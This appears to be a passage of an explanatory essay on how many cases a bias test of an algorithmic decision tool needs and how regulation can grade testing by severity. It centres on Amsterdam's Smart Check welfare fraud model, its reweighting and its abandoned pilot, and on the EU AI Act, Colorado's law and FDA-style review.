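A vendor might accept 1,400 extra errors if each one is a badly cropped photo. But if each error puts an innocent person under suspicion, even 140 may be too many, and the vendor needs a test at least ten times as large as the one for photo cropping.

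Testing subgroups takes many more cases because each subgroup needs its own sample. Two sexes, three ethnic groups and two age bands make 12 subgroups. More comparisons also produce more false alarms, so the tester has to use a stricter significance level. If the tester compares 11 subgroups with a twelfth, chosen in advance, the number of cases needed to distinguish a rate of 1% from a rate of 2% rises from 2,300 to about 4,000 per subgroup, or about 48,000 in all. Testers also have to recruit members of small subgroups deliberately, because a random sample would need 230,000 people to include 2,300 from a subgroup that makes up 1% of users.

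Test cases must also be independent. Ten photos of one woman are less informative than one photo each of ten women, because software that gets a face wrong once will probably get it wrong again. Testers can measure false negatives only on cases the tool should flag. If 3% of welfare applications are fraudulent, testers would need about 77,000 applications from each group to find 2,300 fraudulent ones.

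### Why "no significant difference" is a weak standard

A test with too few cases will usually find no significant difference, even when the groups differ. With 500 cases per group, it would miss a real difference between a rate of 1% in one group and 2% in the other about three times in four. The National Physical Laboratory's rule for the police software has this weakness.

A better rule requires the vendor to show that any gap is smaller than a limit set in advance, which is harder to do with a small sample. Medical researchers use a similar method, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a new drug isn't much worse than an old one. Suppose the limit is one percentage point and a test finds five errors among 500 cases in each group. The measured gap is zero, but its margin of error is 1.2 points, so the true gap could exceed the limit and the vendor must test more people. With 20 errors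 among 2,000 cases in each group, the margin of error is 0.6 points and the vendor passes.

Regulators can also demand more statistical power for severe decisions. At 80% power, one test in five misses a gap of the size it was designed to detect. Cutting that to one in 20 raises the sample needed to detect a gap between rates of 1% and 2% from 2,300 cases per group to about 3,800.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

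Amsterdam tested a welfare fraud model for bias much more carefully than many public bodies do, and the model still failed when the city used it on real applicants. The city had reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud over six years, while using an algorithm to look for likely fraud. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

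Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, a model that city staff began designing in 2019. When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over this screening, send fewer people to investigators and be right about more of them. The city forecast savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

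The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate scores for its inputs, so staff could see what had raised an applicant's risk score. The 15 inputs included previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. It referred anyone who scored above 0.56 to investigators.

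The training data had weaknesses that the choice of inputs couldn't remove. It recorded the judgements of staff, who may have been biased. More than half of its cases were also labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers in practice flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

The city had to choose a measure of fairness before it could judge the model. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, calculated several for the original model.

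| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last measure suggests a bias against Dutch applicants, and the others suggest a bias against non-Dutch ones. The city chose the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That aim is defensible, but the measure makes the bias look milder than the false positive rate does. It shows non-Dutch applicants as about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, compared with 70% under the false positive rate.

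### A correction that passed its tests

In May 2022 the city ran the model on almost a year of recent applications. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they automate a task, and found the opposite pattern: the caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

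The city then reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counts in training. Suppose 40 of 100 Western cases and 60 of 100 non-Western cases were worth investigating. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83 makes both totals about 50. Among the cases not worth investigating, the 60 Western cases count as 0.83 each and the 40 non-Western cases as 1.25, so those totals are also about 50. Nationality then no longer predicts the label in the training data, so inputs that correlate with nationality are less useful to the model for predicting the label.

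In testing, the corrected model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and that reweighting widened this gap, which the city had not tested for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city informally, warned that the model might still discriminate against migrant women even if it treated migrants fairly on average.

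In March 2022, an advisory council that included welfare recipients objected to the project itself, writing that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city had dropped some inputs, including age, because of the council's feedback, but it went ahead with a live trial.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. According to the register, an employee checked each flagged application before a full investigation could begin.

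The city had built the model to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but it flagged more, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The Pulitzer Center's story says that caseworkers screened the same applications separately, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model replaced them, so the city could not compare the two on the same people.

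The model probably produced the extra flags because it had learned from data in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating, which left its threshold too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could easily have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may account for part of it. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, a test would need about 3,200 people of each sex to detect that difference with 80% power, four times as many applications as the pilot covered.

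In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the Amsterdam official in charge of social affairs, nevertheless told the city council that the pilot was over. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating". Amsterdam had in effect demanded evidence that the model was fair instead of waiting for proof that it was biased, which was reasonable for a tool that could send investigators into people's homes. De Koning's team had wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

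### Laws that grade testing by severity

Several laws and proposals sort AI systems or other products by the harm they could do, but they differ in what they then require.

| | How it sorts by severity | Testing before release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lists of high-risk uses and products | Required, against limits the provider defines | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
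| US medical device review | Three classes of device | More evidence for riskier classes | In force |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | List of consequential decisions | No duty to assess impact | Begins in January 2027 |
| Proposed US office for facial recognition | Risk categories | Stricter controls for riskier uses | Proposed in 2020 |

The EU's AI Act lists hiring, education, credit and police work among its high-risk uses. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test these systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Fixing the measure in advance stops a vendor from choosing the most favorable one after the test. But the article doesn't set a maximum acceptable gap, a number of test cases or a list of groups to compare, so a vendor could choose a lenient limit and meet it. New York City's audit law for hiring tools also lacks a pass mark.

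Technical standards were supposed to fill in the detail of these duties, but they are late. The EU gives this as a reason for postponing the duties in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Duties for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Duties for AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028. Cooley also lists a 2030 deadline for some systems intended for public authorities, which would matter for welfare and policing.

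The same regulation makes testing easier in one respect. Testers need data on people's ethnicity to compare ethnic groups, and EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use it, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. The new regulation extends this permission to organisations that deploy high-risk systems and to the makers and users of other AI, where strictly necessary.

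US medical device review is the most established system for matching testing before release to risk. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies sell most low-risk devices, such as bandages, without prior review. For a medium-risk device, a company usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, the company has to submit evidence that the device is safe and effective. Equivalence is a weak protection against bias, because the older device may have worked less well for some groups.

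*Facial Recognition Technologies in the Wild* (Learned-Miller, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020) proposes a federal office that would regulate facial recognition much as the FDA regulates drugs and devices. The office would sort applications by risk and require manufacturers in the higher categories to report statistics on errors and harms. It would also borrow the FDA's concept of intended use, so evidence that a product could safely unlock phones would not justify using it for police searches. If the intended use included a threshold, police could not lower it without new evidence. The researchers accept that an industry body could in theory do this job but prefer a federal office because business priorities don't always match the public's.

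Congress has not created such an office. The National Academies' *Advances in Facial Recognition Technology Have Outpaced Laws, Regulations* made the more modest recommendation that the White House consider an executive order on guidelines for federal agencies.

Colorado has moved away from preventive duties. Its 2024 AI Act would have required organisations to act to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state postponed the law from February to June 2026 (Lowenstein, *Colorado's AI Landscape*), then replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, applies to decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and essential government services. But it drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirement to conduct impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing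 and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

The protections left in Colorado's amended AI law mostly apply after a decision has been made. People can correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, have a human reconsider an adverse decision. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by a US privacy group, points out that many likely users of these tools are exempt and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Correction and review can fix an error that a person notices, such as a wrong salary on file, but they are little use against demographic bias, because a rejected applicant can't see that a tool rejects her group twice as often as others.

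### Whether tests can foresee real use

Critics of strict testing can cite Amsterdam's model, which passed its tests after some adjustment but then treated groups unfairly in real use (Trouw, *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer*, 2025). Learned-Miller and colleagues also argue that technical benchmarks will always fall short. The people a tool assesses change over time, and staff may behave differently once they see a score.

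A test can be worth running even if it misses some problems. Amsterdam's first test caught a large bias against people with non-Western nationalities before it could affect anybody. Some biases may be detectable even without data. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, argues that Rotterdam could have identified the racial and gender biases in its welfare fraud model before using it, by examining the model's categories and their history in the Dutch welfare system. This is easier to say in hindsight, but Rotterdam also skipped a much simpler step. It told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

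The failure in Amsterdam is a good reason to make tests more realistic. A city can run a model silently on incoming applications while caseworkers keep making the decisions. *Article 60* of the AI Act allows tests in real-world conditions for up to six months, with a possible extension. At the pace of Amsterdam's pilot, a six-month test would cover roughly 2,400 to 3,200 applications. That is enough to find a large bias, but at most half of the 6,400 needed to detect the difference between men and women in the example above.

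### What delay costs

Delaying a good tool also does harm. Suppose caseworkers make errors in 5% of their decisions about a group and a new tool would make errors in 3%. At 10,000 decisions a month about that group, a six-month delay causes 1,200 errors that the tool would have prevented. This is true even if the tool's error rate for another group is only 1%. A regulator that blocked every tool with a gap in error rates between groups would sometimes hurt the group it meant to protect.

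But nobody knows the 3% figure without a test. Amsterdam's forecasts of savings assumed that the model would choose cases better than caseworkers did, and in the pilot it didn't. Testing also doesn't always cause the delay. Idemia's face search algorithm did very well in a test published in 2025, and British police still don't have it.

The testing standard should account for how severe the harm would be from delaying a tool, as well as from releasing a flawed one. When a hospital chooses patients for extra care, each month it uses a poor method leaves sick people without help, so a regulator could reasonably accept a shorter test of a replacement. The regulator can require longer testing for a tool that mainly saves staff time, because delaying it does less harm.

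### When the human process is worse

After the Smart Check pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the return to caseworkers "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human agents, and noted that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

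There are some reasons to hold a model to a higher standard than caseworkers. One model applies the same bias to every applicant in a city, whereas caseworkers differ, and an applicant can try to explain an odd-looking bank statement to a caseworker. But a model is easier to test on thousands of cases and easier to change.

The fairest approach is to test the existing process as well, and release the tool only if it makes fewer errors overall and leaves no group worse off by more than a set margin. Smart Check would have failed this test too, since it flagged more people than the existing process did, and no more accurately. A city that runs such a comparison should also act on what it learns about its staff. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

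### General models with unknown uses

The maker of a chatbot can't foresee every decision it will be used for, so no single level of severity can set the standard of testing. The maker couldn't possibly test every use as strictly as the most severe decisions require, but a standard set for the mildest would leave people such as job applicants unprotected.

Under the AI Act, a company that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use takes over the provider's duties. This makes the organisation that knows the use responsible, but an employer with 200 applicants a year would need decades to collect 2,300 cases per group. The original provider may not have to help either. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes an exception for providers that expressly forbid turning their system into a high-risk one.

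Prohibiting a use in the terms of service is a fair alternative to testing for it if the maker enforces the prohibition. But a maker that knows many customers use its model for hiring should test the model for that use, because it can no longer claim ignorance and is often the only party that could pool enough cases for a proper test.

### Staged release, monitoring and preset withdrawal

Staged release limits N, the number of decisions a tool makes before anyone knows how well it works. Suppose the vendor in the first example starts with 5% of the decisions. In three months the tool makes 1,500 decisions about the group, and an error rate that is 2 percentage points higher causes 30 extra errors instead of 2,800. If the error rates are 1% and 3%, detecting the gap takes about 760 cases per group. Three months is therefore long enough, provided someone finds out quickly which decisions were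 wrong.

Staged release works much less well for rare errors. At 500 decisions a month, it would take almost four years to tell an error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%. So when rare errors do severe harm, as in police searches, most of the evidence has to come from tests that affect nobody. The first people subject to a new tool also bear more of the risk, so the first stage should cover decisions that staff can still reverse.

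Monitoring shortens T by revealing bias sooner. The AI Act still requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, although Steptoe reports that the Commission will now publish guidance instead of a binding template. The main practical problem is that organisations often learn the right answer only for people the tool flagged. If a welfare office never investigates anyone with a low score, it can't count the cases its model missed. Investigating a small random sample of low scorers would solve this, though it would bother some innocent people.

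Frequent checks also cause false alarms. An organisation that tests for bias every month at the 5% significance level has about an even chance of at least one false alarm in 14 months, even if the tool is fair. It should use a stricter level for each check, or it may learn to ignore the alarms.

Monitoring achieves nothing if nobody acts on it, and after release people have reasons not to act, because the vendor has spent the money and users have come to rely on the tool. An organisation can guard against this by writing down before release which results will end the tool's use, who will make the decision and what will replace the tool. One such result can be evidence of harm, for example a significant gap of more than one point. For severe decisions, the organisation should also withdraw the tool if it can't show within six months that the gap is below the limit. Without such a deadline,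 a tool that nobody has enough data to judge could stay in use for years.

A strict preset limit will sometimes remove a useful tool because of bad luck in a small sample. Preset conditions also bind only if the organisation can't quietly drop them, as Britain's police chiefs dropped their higher threshold. For decisions as severe as these, an outside body should have to approve any change to them.
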